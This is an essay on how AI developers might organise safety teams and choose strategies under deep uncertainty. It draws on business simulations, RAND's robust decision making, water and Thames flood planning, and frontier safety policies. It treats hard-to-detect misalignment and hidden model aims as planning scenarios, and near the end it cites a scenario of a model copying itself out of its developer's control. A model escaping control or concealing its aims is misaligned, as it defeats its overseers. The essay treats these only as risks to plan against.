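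The model also averages contributions, so contributions of 1, 1, 1 and 0 score higher than four contributions of 0.7. Averaging suits a business better than it suits security, where one unguarded entrance can make the other defenses useless.

### Dividing for a while

Small steps can leave a company on a low peak, but having one central office make all the decisions may not be the best remedy. In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) simulated a centralised firm, a firm with two independent divisions, and a firm that started with two divisions and later reunited them. When interactions between decisions were pervasive, the temporarily divided firm performed best in the long run, although exploring separately lowered its performance at first. The best length for the divided period tended to grow as interactions increased.

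Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) simulate how this happens in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*. Each firm had eight decisions, all of which affected one another. In the integrated firm, one department considered changing one decision at a time and adopted only changes that raised the whole firm's performance. The decentralised firm split the decisions equally between two departments, and each adopted any change that raised the average contribution of its own four decisions to performance. The reintegrating firm was decentralised for 50 periods, then switched to the integrated arrangement.

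Rivkin and Siggelkow simulated the three firms for 200 periods on each of 1,000 random landscapes. The integrated firm was ahead of the decentralised one early on, because the decentralised firm's two departments kept undoing each other's improvements. Later, the decentralised firm overtook the integrated one, and the reintegrating firm did better than either.

A company can gain from selfish departments because they sometimes leave a low peak by accident. Suppose the values in version A divide between the two teams as follows:

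| | Security | Evaluation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Isolation only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rewritten tests only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both changes | 3 | 5 | 8 |

A central office that considered one change at a time would forbid isolation, because the company's score would fall from 5 to 3. A security team that cared only about its own score would go ahead, since that score would rise from 1 to 3. The evaluators' tests would then be worth nothing, so they would rewrite them, and the company's score would rise to 8. With other numbers, the teams could just as easily keep lowering the company's score, so the company needs to link their decisions again at some point.

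A period of division does not help in some conditions. When decisions did not interact, all three firms reached the highest peak, and the decentralised firm got there sooner than the integrated one because its departments worked in parallel. A firm that started close to the highest peak did better if it stayed integrated, since a period of division could lead it away from the peak.

Rivkin and Siggelkow compare this with the arrival of internet share trading. The broker Charles Schwab set up a separate electronic unit in 1995, with its own building, prices and accounts. Customers found the two sets of prices and services confusing, and in 1998 the company merged the businesses, keeping practices from both. The fund manager Vanguard already dealt with customers directly and by post, so it had less to change and never created a separate unit. Both histories fit the model, but Rivkin and Siggelkow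 acknowledge that Schwab may simply have made a mistake and corrected it.

Their integrated firm is also a poor example of comprehensive planning. It judged each proposal by its effect on the whole firm, but it never considered changing two decisions at once. Eight yes-or-no decisions have only 256 combinations, and a planner who compared them all would have found the highest peak immediately. The result is evidence against a central office that takes only small steps, but it is little evidence against one that can compare whole combinations. Such comparisons may be realistic for a few closely linked decisions.

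The simulated managers also knew exactly how a proposed change would affect the contributions they were responsible for. Alignment researchers seldom know this about a change in training, so they might unknowingly adopt changes that make things worse.

### Overlap that looks unnecessary

Thompson's advice to group closely dependent work together also has a limit. Rivkin and Siggelkow simulated a problem that divided into two sets of four decisions, with no interactions between the sets. In one arrangement, each department had one complete set, and in the other, each had half of each set. They ran both arrangements with and without a chief executive who chose among the departments' proposals.

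The mixed arrangement did best with a chief executive, even though it created avoidable dependence between departments, and worst without one. The clean division came in between, and adding a chief executive to it made no difference because there was nothing left to coordinate.

Each set of four linked decisions has 3.2 peaks on average, so a department working alone can easily settle on a poor one. When departments share a problem, a change by one makes the other reconsider its own choices. In Rivkin and Siggelkow's example, the stylists of a new Toyota Celica proposed a more exciting front panel. The manufacturing engineers then had to rethink their tooling, and their suggestions led to further changes in the design. A chief engineer managed the exchange.

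A developer might get some of this benefit by having security staff review the design of the evaluators' tests, even when the tests have no obvious bearing on security. However, the simulation doesn't account for the advantages of simplicity. Clear ownership makes it easier to notice that nobody is guarding a copy of the weights, and a mixed arrangement without a capable coordinator would be worse than one that clearly divides responsibilities.

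### Turbulence, complexity and the powers of team leaders

A slow search is less useful if conditions change before it finishes. In *Speed and Search*, Siggelkow and Rivkin (2005) varied turbulence (change in a firm's surroundings) and complexity (interactions among its decisions). Firms did better in turbulent settings if they improved quickly and in complex settings if they searched widely. Firms that faced both had to balance speed against breadth.

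Letting teams explore separately for a time is riskier for a frontier AI developer than for a firm in a stable industry. Strong interactions between teams' decisions are a reason to keep the teams apart for a long time, but if a new model arrives halfway through, the company may have accepted the drawbacks of separation without getting the benefit.

Siggelkow and Rivkin also found that the effects of an organisation's design depended on department heads' powers, such as withholding information, controlling the agenda, vetoing proposals or acting alone. Giving people at the bottom of a firm more capacity to study options could even slow the firm's improvement and narrow its search. More analysis by each team helps the company less when team leaders can choose what others see. Suppose a team leader may send two proposals to the chief executive. If the leader has studied ten options, she can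 send the two that best suit her own team. If she has had time to study only two, she has to send both, and one of them may be better for the company.

*Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) uses an economic model to show that a centralised company can adapt to local information better than a decentralised one, even when lower-level managers know more and have almost no conflicts of interest. Stronger competition makes adaptation more important, so it can favour centralisation. The common argument for leaving decisions to separate teams, that they know local conditions best and can respond faster, therefore doesn't always hold.

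For example, if evaluators find signs of an unexpected danger, they may need computing power that another team is using. They know more about the danger than anyone at headquarters, but they would have to persuade the other team to give up the computing power, while headquarters can reassign it at once. But headquarters can do this only if the evaluators tell it what they have found.

The results in these papers follow from stated assumptions, and Siggelkow and Rivkin present theirs as hypotheses for researchers to test on real organisations. Together, the papers show that "fast change requires independent teams" isn't a safe general rule, but they don't show how often real companies would do better with central control.

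### How many common rules?

Common rules take the least effort of Thompson's forms of coordination, but a company can have too many or too few. *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) studies this with a different kind of simulation. Each business opportunity is a string of ten ones and zeros. A company's rule fixes some of the digits, and the company guesses the rest. If enough digits match the opportunity's, the company gains the value of the opportunity.

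Guessing used ten times as much of a company's attention as following a rule, and the company had limited attention in each period. Davis and colleagues measured structure by how many of the ten digits a rule fixed. In their baseline experiment, companies did best when rules fixed three digits. Performance fell when rules fixed more or fewer, and it fell more steeply with fewer.

They then varied four kinds of change in the market. Companies did better when opportunities arrived faster, and worse when opportunities were more complex or harder to interpret, but the best amount of structure stayed the same. It fell only when opportunities became less predictable, meaning they shared less of a pattern for rules to match. A wide range of structure worked about equally well in predictable markets, but only a narrow range did in unpredictable ones.

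Davis and colleagues also summarised the relationship in a formula, where *x* is the amount of structure and *u* is unpredictability:

performance = ln(*ux*)/(*ux*)

Performance is highest when the amount of structure, *x*, equals *e*/*u*, where *u* is unpredictability and *e* is about 2.72. The best amount of structure is about 2.7 when *u* is 1 and about 5.4 when *u* is 0.5. The formula gives the same best performance, about 0.37, at every level of unpredictability. This conflicts with their conclusion that even well-organised companies capture fewer opportunities in unpredictable markets. They offer the formula as an aid to understanding the simulation, and it is weak evidence on its own.

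The simulation has no separate teams, so it doesn't show how closely teams should consult one another. It does suggest that a company with hardly any common rules should add some, even if it isn't sure which are best, because otherwise its staff spend their attention working out what to do each time. It also treats the speed of change separately from its unpredictability, and on this evidence a developer whose models improve quickly but along familiar lines would have no reason to cut back its rules.

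### When a bad trial is not survivable

Much of the value of flexibility in the simulation by Davis and colleagues comes from being able to try again after a failure. Suppose the digits follow no pattern and a company needs to match at least six out of ten. If it guesses all ten, it has about a 38% chance of success. A failed opportunity usually stays available for a while, so the company can guess again, and its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is about 91%. A company whose rule fixed all ten digits would have the same 38% chance at first, but if it failed, it would keep failing because it would repeat the same actions.

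In the simulation, a failed attempt uses up the company's attention but does no other harm. Guessing is attractive because it allows more attempts, but those extra attempts would also make it dangerous if some failures were fatal. Davis and colleagues say that in predictable surroundings, where rules reduce the number and size of mistakes, organisations that must minimise mistakes, such as nuclear power plants, can use very extensive rules with little loss of performance. In their unpredictable markets, however, large mistakes occurred at every level of structure. A developer that needs to avoid mistakes in unpredictable conditions therefore can't count on either rules or improvisation to prevent them.

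The simulation also leaves out prohibitions, an important kind of safety rule, because its rules are only ways of pursuing an opportunity. A prohibition such as "never connect an untested model to the internet" can prevent a disaster even when nobody can predict what the next model will do.

Temporary division also depends on the company surviving bad trials. Suppose that, if nothing goes badly wrong, dividing the company for a time raises its eventual performance from 90% to 95% of the best possible. If the division also creates a risk of ruin, and ruin counts as zero, the gain vanishes once the total risk exceeds about 5%. Spread over 50 periods, that is about 0.1% per period. A catastrophe that harmed the public would count as far below zero, so the acceptable risk would be smaller still.

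In the two-team example, the danger comes after the network is isolated and before the evaluators have rewritten their tests. The company's value is 3 during this time, but the evaluators' score of 0 matters more, because the company has no working tests. A week without them may be harmless if nobody is training or using a new model. But if a dangerous model arrives before the tests are rewritten, the company could miss it, and reaching a value of 8 later would not undo the harm.

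The company can avoid much of this risk by exploring changes before putting them into practice. Toyota's stylists and engineers forced changes to one another's plans while the car was still a design, so a bad idea wasted some work but never reached a customer. Similarly, the security team could isolate a copy of the test network, and the evaluators could rewrite their tests on the copy while the old tests kept running. Both teams would switch over only when the new arrangement worked. This method works only for changes that teams can judge in a design or a copy, and copying a network is much easier than realistically rehearsing how a more capable model will behave.

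## How can a developer choose a strategy without agreed probabilities?

A developer that can't do a trial run of its safety strategy can still test it against imagined futures. Suppose it has to decide whether to spend its safety budget for the next few years on alignment research, on security and containment (limiting what a model can reach), or on a mix of the two. Its staff score each strategy in three futures and treat these as the only possibilities. The scores below are invented. The number in brackets is the strategy's regret, which is the difference between its score and the best score in the same column.

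| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Misalignment that is hard to detect | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research alone | 90 (0) | 30 (50) | 60 (0) | 50 |
| Security and containment alone | 50 (40) | 80 (0) | 40 (20) | 40 |
| Mix | 75 (15) | 65 (15) | 55 (5) | 15 |

Research is most useful if AI progress is slow, because the researchers have time to finish. If progress is fast, dangerous models arrive before the research is ready, and strong security is more useful.

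The company's forecasters assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to the three futures. The expected value of research is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 78, compared with 70 for the mix and 51 for security. A company that trusts the forecast should choose research.

### Why one forecast makes a brittle plan

Research also has the lowest score in the table, 30, if progress is fast. Optimising for a forecast tends to produce plans with this weakness, because money spent on an unlikely future lowers the expected value and the planner cuts it. The more confident the forecast is, the less protection remains if it is wrong.

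Forecasts can also hide an assumption that determines the result. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2007 debate in the US Congress over whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

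RAND researchers varied that payment from nothing to the full loss, along with 16 other uncertain quantities, and ran a model on thousands of combinations. The guarantee saved taxpayers money under a wide range of assumptions, and the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion with almost any other figure for the payment. Congress renewed the guarantee.

A developer can treat its own forecast in the same way, by asking how likely fast progress would have to be to change the decision. Keep slow progress and hard-to-detect misalignment in the ratio 7 to 2, as in the forecast. If progress isn't fast, research then averages (7 × 90 + 2 × 60)/9 = 83.3 and the mix averages (7 × 75 + 2 × 55)/9 = 70.6, so research leads by 12.8 before rounding. If progress is fast, the mix leads by 35. With *p* as the probability of fast progress, the two strategies are equal when

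12.8 × (1 − *p*) = 35 × *p*

which gives *p* = 12.8/47.8, or about 27%. Above that the mix is better than research, and above about 60% security alone is better than either.

Two executives who estimate the probability of fast progress at 5% and 20% therefore don't need to agree on a number, since both should choose research. The same is true of two executives at 30% and 55%, who should both choose the mix. But executives at 10% and 40% still disagree about what to do, and forecasts of AI progress differ by at least that much.

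### Choosing by regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. Under this rule, a developer finds each strategy's largest regret and chooses the strategy for which it is smallest. Here that is the mix, whose largest regret is 15, compared with 40 and 50 for the other two strategies.

If the forecasters are right, the company gives up 8 points of expected value by choosing the mix for this protection. The rule also ignores evidence about the odds, so it would still recommend the mix if everyone agreed that fast progress had a 1% chance, when the expected loss would be about 12 points. A defender of forecasting can fairly object that this loss is too large when the forecast deserves trust, as it often does for a misuse filter with thousands of past cases. The rule is more attractive when nobody can justify an estimate of 1% over one of 30%.

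Other rules for choosing without probabilities can give different answers. Abraham Wald's rule picks the strategy with the best worst case, which is again the mix, at 55. A rule that picks the strategy that comes first in the most futures would choose research, which does so in two of the three. A team that wants a "robust" strategy therefore has to say which rule it means, preferably before it sees the scores.

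### Robust decision making, step by step

Real strategies face more than three possible futures. RAND researchers developed robust decision making to test plans against hundreds or thousands of them. The method grew partly out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s over computer simulations of war. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome before the British fleet arrived. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight, and the sceptics asked what that insight was worth.

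Robust decision making gives one answer, which is that a model too crude to predict events may still show which conditions would ruin a plan. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its aim as better decisions, with no need for better predictions. The method has five main steps:

1. **List the strategies.** The people involved agree on goals, candidate strategies and the main uncertainties. A developer's uncertainties might include the speed of progress, how well its tests detect hidden aims, and what its rivals do. Nobody has to agree on the odds.
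2. **Simulate them.** Analysts build a model that links strategies and conditions to results. They run each strategy through many futures, each with a different combination of conditions.
3. **Find where each one fails.** A statistical program looks for a short description that covers most of a strategy's failures and few of its successes.
4. **Revise.** The group changes a strategy to deal with its main weakness, and the analysts run it again.
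5. **Compare what remains.** The group looks at what each surviving strategy gives up, and at how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify the more expensive ones.

In the budget example, suppose the company calls any score below 50 a failure. Research fails only when progress is fast, so the company moves some of its money to security. The resulting mix passes in all three futures but gives up 15 points if progress is slow. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes the same cycle of proposing a strategy, finding groups of futures in which it fails, and weighing the trade-offs of hedging against them.

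The third step is the main difference from an ordinary sensitivity test, in which an analyst changes one assumption at a time. A plan may work if research is slow or if a skilled thief targets the developer, but fail if both happen. Testing each condition separately would miss this failure.

### Assumptions and scenarios

If a developer has no model worth running, it can use assumption-based planning, a simpler method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. The method requires only a written plan. Planners read it to find the load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would make the plan fail, and ask which of them could fail during the plan's lifetime.

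Suppose a company plans to release a model once its evaluators have found no dangerous capability. The company is assuming that the tests bring out the model's full ability and that nobody steals the weights first. Both assumptions could easily fail. For each one, the planners look for shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare the company in case it happens. The company could reduce the number of staff who can copy the weights (shaping) and install misuse filters strong enough for a model more capable than this one appeared in testing (hedging). The planners also choose signposts to warn them that an assumption is failing.

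The hardest part is noticing unwritten assumptions. Everyone at a company may assume that a model's developers will be the first to learn what it can do. An outsider asked to find ways the plan could fail is more likely to question this than the people who wrote it.

In scenario planning, participants imagine a few different futures for the outside world, usually as stories, and ask how the organisation would fare in each. The method's reputation comes largely from Royal Dutch Shell, which began using it in the late 1960s and responded well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

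In a common version of scenario planning, planners combine the two uncertainties they consider most important into four scenarios. They choose these uncertainties before testing the plan, so they may pick a dramatic one that hardly affects the plan and leave out a dull one that would ruin it. Robust decision making tests the plan first, then builds scenarios from the conditions under which it failed. However, a story about four futures is much easier to explain to a board than a statistical summary of two thousand.

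### Water for the Inland Empire

RAND tried these approaches on the same problem at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected to serve another 300,000 by 2025. In its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but the plan didn't account for climate change. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops at which RAND presented its results to the agency.

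The researchers first made four ordinary scenarios from two uncertainties, the climate and whether the agency met its goals. In *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008), a slightly warmer and wetter climate led to no shortages, whether or not the agency met its goals. A hotter and drier climate led to shortages in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and in 42% if it missed them.

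They then ran the plan through 200 futures, which differed in climate, in how well the agency carried out its plan, and in other conditions. They counted the plan as failing if the combined cost of water supply and shortages exceeded $3.75 billion, at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

Three conditions in combination caused most of the trouble:

- rainfall dropped by at least 10%;
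- the share of rain soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%;
- climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

Lempert and colleagues say that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three factors occur. This is a little too reassuring, because the three factors explain 70% of the high-cost cases in Lempert's slides, which leaves about 36 cases with other explanations.

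The researchers compared the original plan with versions that added investments at once, versions that the agency would review every five years and correct if supplies fell too far behind, and versions that did both:

| Plan | Futures in which it failed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original plan, fixed for 25 years | about 120 |
| Original plan, with reviews and corrections | about 30 |
| The same, with early investment in recycling and in storing water for dry years | 25 |

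Most of the reduction in failures came from allowing the agency to change course. The early investments removed only about five more failures, though an agency that doubted its ability to react in time might still want them. Making every proposed investment immediately would have removed nearly all the failures even without reviews, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that the agency chose the third plan in the table.

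The agency's own account is less enthusiastic. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz, 2015), a set of case studies for water utilities, draws on an interview with the agency's former general manager, Richard Atwater. It reports that managers found robust decision making slightly more useful than the alternatives. The managers rejected a forecast based on probabilities, which put the chance of a shortage under the plan at only 7% if the agency met its goals, because they didn't believe the probabilities.

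But the managers also found the charts hard to read without a consultant, and the analysis was expensive. When the researchers expanded it to more than 2,000 futures, it no longer identified a small set of threats to watch. The agency went back to scenario planning.

Raucher and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether the analysis mattered. They say its results led decision-makers to expand and speed up their investment in recycled water and in removing salt from groundwater, but also that the additional analysis didn't affect the final decision. Atwater himself couldn't tell whether support for the plan grew because of the results or because a respected organisation had led the discussions.

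The method was easier to use at the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which already had detailed models of its supplies. A district planner said that starting from scratch would have taken a great deal of money and labour. The district ran many thousands of cases and found that climate change threatened its plan only when combined with other problems, such as unexpectedly high demand. Lempert (2016) describes a larger study that tested strategies over 24,000 paths into the future and scored them on 26 measures.

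Frontier developers have nothing like these water models. Engineers disagree about how much rain will fall but know roughly what happens to a reservoir when it doesn't, whereas alignment researchers disagree even about how an AI model acquires its aims. A simulation of safety strategies would have to include several rival theories of this, and a strategy that did well under only one of them would not be robust.

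### Do people decide better with these methods?

According to Lempert, participants in the water agency's workshops agreed strongly that the results of robust decision making were usable in planning, but disagreed strongly that they were easy to explain. They agreed somewhat that ordinary scenarios were usable and easy to explain. After the last workshop, 40% thought bad effects from climate change were more likely than they had believed before. The analysis can therefore change minds, though this isn't evidence that the new opinions were more accurate.

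Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran a more controlled test in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

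Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment. All three used students, and two disagreed about whether it made people more confident. The researchers therefore studied working experts, running workshops for American transport planners in which executives, officials and others judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert first worked through one scenario and then heard about the rest.

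At a state transport department, 55% of the experts' 343 judgments changed in some way, and at a port, 69% of 285 did. Overall confidence hardly changed. At the port, it averaged 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after. The experts came to favour projects that would be useful in the scenario they had worked on and turned against projects that would not. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of making some investments.

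The workshops had no control group, because the planners needed every expert's advice, so the discussions alone may have caused some of these changes. Still, a developer's security team that is given only a scenario about theft may leave the exercise wanting more security partly because of that scenario, so each team should work through several.

None of these studies measured whether organisations that used the methods ended up better off. That would be hard to establish even in water planning, because an agency can observe how its plan performs in only one future. If rainfall stays adequate, a fragile plan and a robust one may both look fine in 2030.

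### How the lists affect the answer

The choice also depends on which futures the planners list. Suppose the developer in the budget example adds a fourth, in which a foreign intelligence service makes a determined attempt to steal the weights. In that future security scores 70, research scores 5, and the mix scores only 25, because half-finished defences would stop few spies. The mix now has a regret of 45, while security's largest regret in any future is 40, so the developer chooses security. The new future can change the choice even if it is unlikely, so someone who wants a particular strategy may be able to get it chosen by adding a future that favours it.

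Counting failures has the opposite weakness, because the count depends on how the analysts chose the futures. The 120 failures in 200 futures therefore don't mean that the water plan had a 60% chance of failing. If the analysts had included more dry futures, the count would probably have risen. Listing the same future twice also affects the count, but it doesn't affect minimax regret.

Regret can also change when someone adds a strategy that nobody adopts. Suppose a manager proposes handing most alignment research to AI systems, which would score 130 if progress is slow, 20 if it is fast and 5 if misalignment is hard to detect. In the original three futures, its largest regret is 60. But it raises the best score for slow progress from 90 to 130, which increases the other strategies' regrets there:

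| | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Research alone | 50 | 50 |
| Security and containment alone | 40 | 80 |
| Mix | 15 | 55 |
| Research by AI systems | not listed | 60 |

Research alone now has the lowest maximum regret, although neither its scores nor the mix's have changed. This is a serious objection to using minimax regret as an automatic rule. Planners can reduce the problem by removing options they would never carry out and checking whether the choice changes. They can also compare each option's worst score, which doesn't depend on the other options. The mix's worst score is still the highest, at 55.

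The scoring scale matters most where a catastrophe is possible. In the original table, the mix scores only 5 points worse than research if misalignment is hard to detect. If those 5 points represent a difference in the chance of human survival, they may deserve far more weight than 5 points of commercial delay. If a point in that future counts more than ten times as much as a point in the others, the mix's regret there exceeds 50, and research has the smallest maximum regret. Staff who agree on every forecast can still choose different strategies because they value the outcomes differently.

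No method can test a plan against a future that nobody has imagined, but computers can help a little by searching for futures that planners have overlooked. In an early study of climate policy, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes alone with taxes combined with subsidies for clean technology. They used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures, which all matched the history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in later emissions. The combination usually had lower regret. A program then searched the inputs they had not examined closely for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and found no plausible ones. But it could search only the futures the model could produce. Similarly, a model of Channel Tunnel traffic that left out low-cost airlines could not have produced a future in which those airlines affected traffic.

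### Uses in AI strategy

Researchers have begun to recommend these ideas for AI, though published work consists mostly of proposals. Mengesha argues that robust decision making would shift developers' attention from what will happen to which actions hold up across many futures. He doesn't run such an analysis, but he describes futures for which current frontier safety policies lack explicit responses. In one, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous the situation is. In another, a cyberattack disrupts the safety procedures of biological laboratories.

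Mengesha also proposes a public registry to which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would submit their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. This would partly answer the objection about lists, because a company couldn't leave out scenarios its plan handles badly, though the panel would also overlook some scenarios.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also starts from deep uncertainty, but it addresses governments. It recommends that they be able to act early and on a large scale, make rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. These are sensible features for a robust policy, but a regulator would still need to compare how specific policies would perform in different futures.

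Developers may first have to list the ways people could misuse their systems, so that they can test a strategy against each one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't do this systematically. It also finds no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk management.

Raucher and colleagues say that water utilities can follow the method's basic principles without extensive modelling, and a developer could do the same with a table like the one for the safety budget. Its staff would mostly be guessing at the scores, so they should check how far off the guesses could be without changing the choice. In the original table, any one of the mix's scores could be 24 points too high and the mix would still have the lowest maximum regret. But if half the budget bought too little security to be effective, the mix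 might score only 35 when progress is fast, 30 points less than the staff had assumed. Security alone would then have the lowest maximum regret, so the company should find out how much security half the budget would buy before it chooses the mix.

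## How can a plan be built to change when the evidence changes?

In the Inland Empire study, most of the improvement came from letting the water agency correct its plan every five years. But a promise to review a plan doesn't ensure that anyone can still act on what the review finds. A reservoir may take longer to build than the water will last, or an earlier decision may have used up the land it needs. An adaptive plan is meant to prevent this by specifying in advance what to do now, what to watch, and which measurements will trigger the next step.

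### Sell-by dates and alternative routes

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for writing such plans. The method assumes that most measures stop working well enough once conditions change by a certain amount. A sea wall of a given height, for example, no longer protects a town well enough once the sea passes a certain level. Haasnoot and colleagues call that level the wall's adaptation tipping point, and the date when the sea reaches it the wall's sell-by date. The tipping point is the same in every scenario, but the sell-by date comes sooner if the sea rises faster. Planners need only a rough date, such as "in about 50 years, and between 40 and 60".

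The method has eight steps before the plan takes effect:

1. Define success in measurable terms and list the main uncertainties.
2. Compare present and possible future conditions with the targets, to see where existing policy would fall short.
3. List actions that could close the gap.
4. Estimate each action's sell-by date in many scenarios, and drop the actions that don't work.
5. Join the remaining actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one stops meeting the targets.
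6. Pick a few preferred pathways, usually two to four, that suit people with different priorities.
7. Choose signposts and triggers, and prepare actions to keep each pathway on course.
8. Write down what to do now, what can wait, and what to do now so that later choices stay open.

The planners can draw the pathways like a metro map, with a station wherever they could change from one action to another. In an example by Haasnoot and colleagues, existing policy starts missing its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario, and action C would in all but one. Action B would last only about five years. A planner might reasonably choose C if it were cheap and they could still change to another action later.

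They tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water and has to drain into a rising sea. Existing policy looked adequate for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about ten more. After that, the government could raise the lake and its dykes along with the sea, which would also let the lake store extra water for droughts. Alternatively, it could install large pumps and keep the lake at its present level, but it would give up that extra storage, so a planner who looked only at flood protection could rule out a drought measure by accident.

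This was a simplified illustration. As with robust decision making, the case for the method rests mostly on its logic and on whether organisations can use it.

### London's flood defences

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is an example of an adaptive plan in use. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with its partners in 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, the estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people. The defences include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London.

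The agency closes the barrier to keep storm tides out of central London. As the sea rises, the agency will have to close the gates against a growing number of ordinary high tides, leaving less time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open more often. The table combines the thresholds in the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) with the deadlines in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The "extreme water level" is the level the river has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year, and heights are above the British map datum.

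| What the agency watches | Threshold | Work to finish before then | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme water level at Southend | 5.24 m | Raise downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 m | 2040 |
| Barrier closures | 50 a year on average | Raise upstream defences by 0.5 m | 2050 |
| Extreme water level at the barrier | 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m | 2070 |
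| Barrier closures | 50 a year again | Raise upstream defences by another 0.5 m | 2090 |

The agency hasn't yet decided what to do about the barrier. It has seven options, including improving the present one, adding areas of marsh that can hold floodwater, and building a new barrier further downstream. It will choose by 2040, because design and construction take many years. To keep its choices open until then, it needs rights to land for all seven options, including barriers it may never build. It has to secure those rights by 2050.

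The existing defences stop being good enough at these thresholds, so the agency has to act well before it reaches them. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how to find the latest safe time to start. Planners estimate when an indicator will reach its threshold and count back by the lead time, which is how long the work takes to plan and build. Because the estimate may be wrong, they count back from the earliest plausible date instead of the most likely one.

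The sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, it rises about 11 cm in the 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. If storm tides rise equally fast, the agency has to choose while they are still 11 cm below the barrier's limit. If the rate doubled, the agency would have to choose while they were still 22 cm below the limit.

The plan has already changed once in an important way. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a computer model that simulates many possible futures for the barrier, taking into account newer climate data and tidal cycles that last several years. As a result, the agency brought forward the first raising of London's upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the second from 2100 to 2090. The agency's policy in such reviews is to change the dates but not the required heights.

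The plan's thresholds are not entirely fixed. When Ramsbottom and Reeder wrote, the draft allowed 70 closures a year, but the present limit is a stricter 50. The plan also accepts growing flood risk in some marshy areas, where better defences would protect few buildings.

The Thames plan shows that a public body can maintain an adaptive plan for over a decade and tighten its deadlines when the outlook worsens. It doesn't yet show that an adaptive plan produces better results than a fixed one, because the most expensive decision is still to come. The agency also has advantages that an AI developer lacks. It can measure the water directly, it knows roughly what happens when water goes over a wall, and it can leave five years between reviews of its indicators because the sea usually rises only a couple of centimetres in that time. An AI capability that doubled every four months would grow more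 than 32,000-fold over the same period.

### Frontier safety policies as adaptive plans

A frontier safety policy has much the same form. The signposts are capability evaluations, the triggers are its thresholds, and the later actions are the safeguards that each threshold requires. Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers for raising their safety requirements.

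The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025). OpenAI's rules may soon change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company planned to rewrite them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
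|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Safeguards | The company's own plans, such as filters, access controls and protection of weights, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Graded security for weights, and a safety case before release |
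| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer under version 2.2, with similar governance since | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to use or sell it. The Environment Agency also judges its own indicators, but outsiders can check a tide gauge more easily than an unreleased model.

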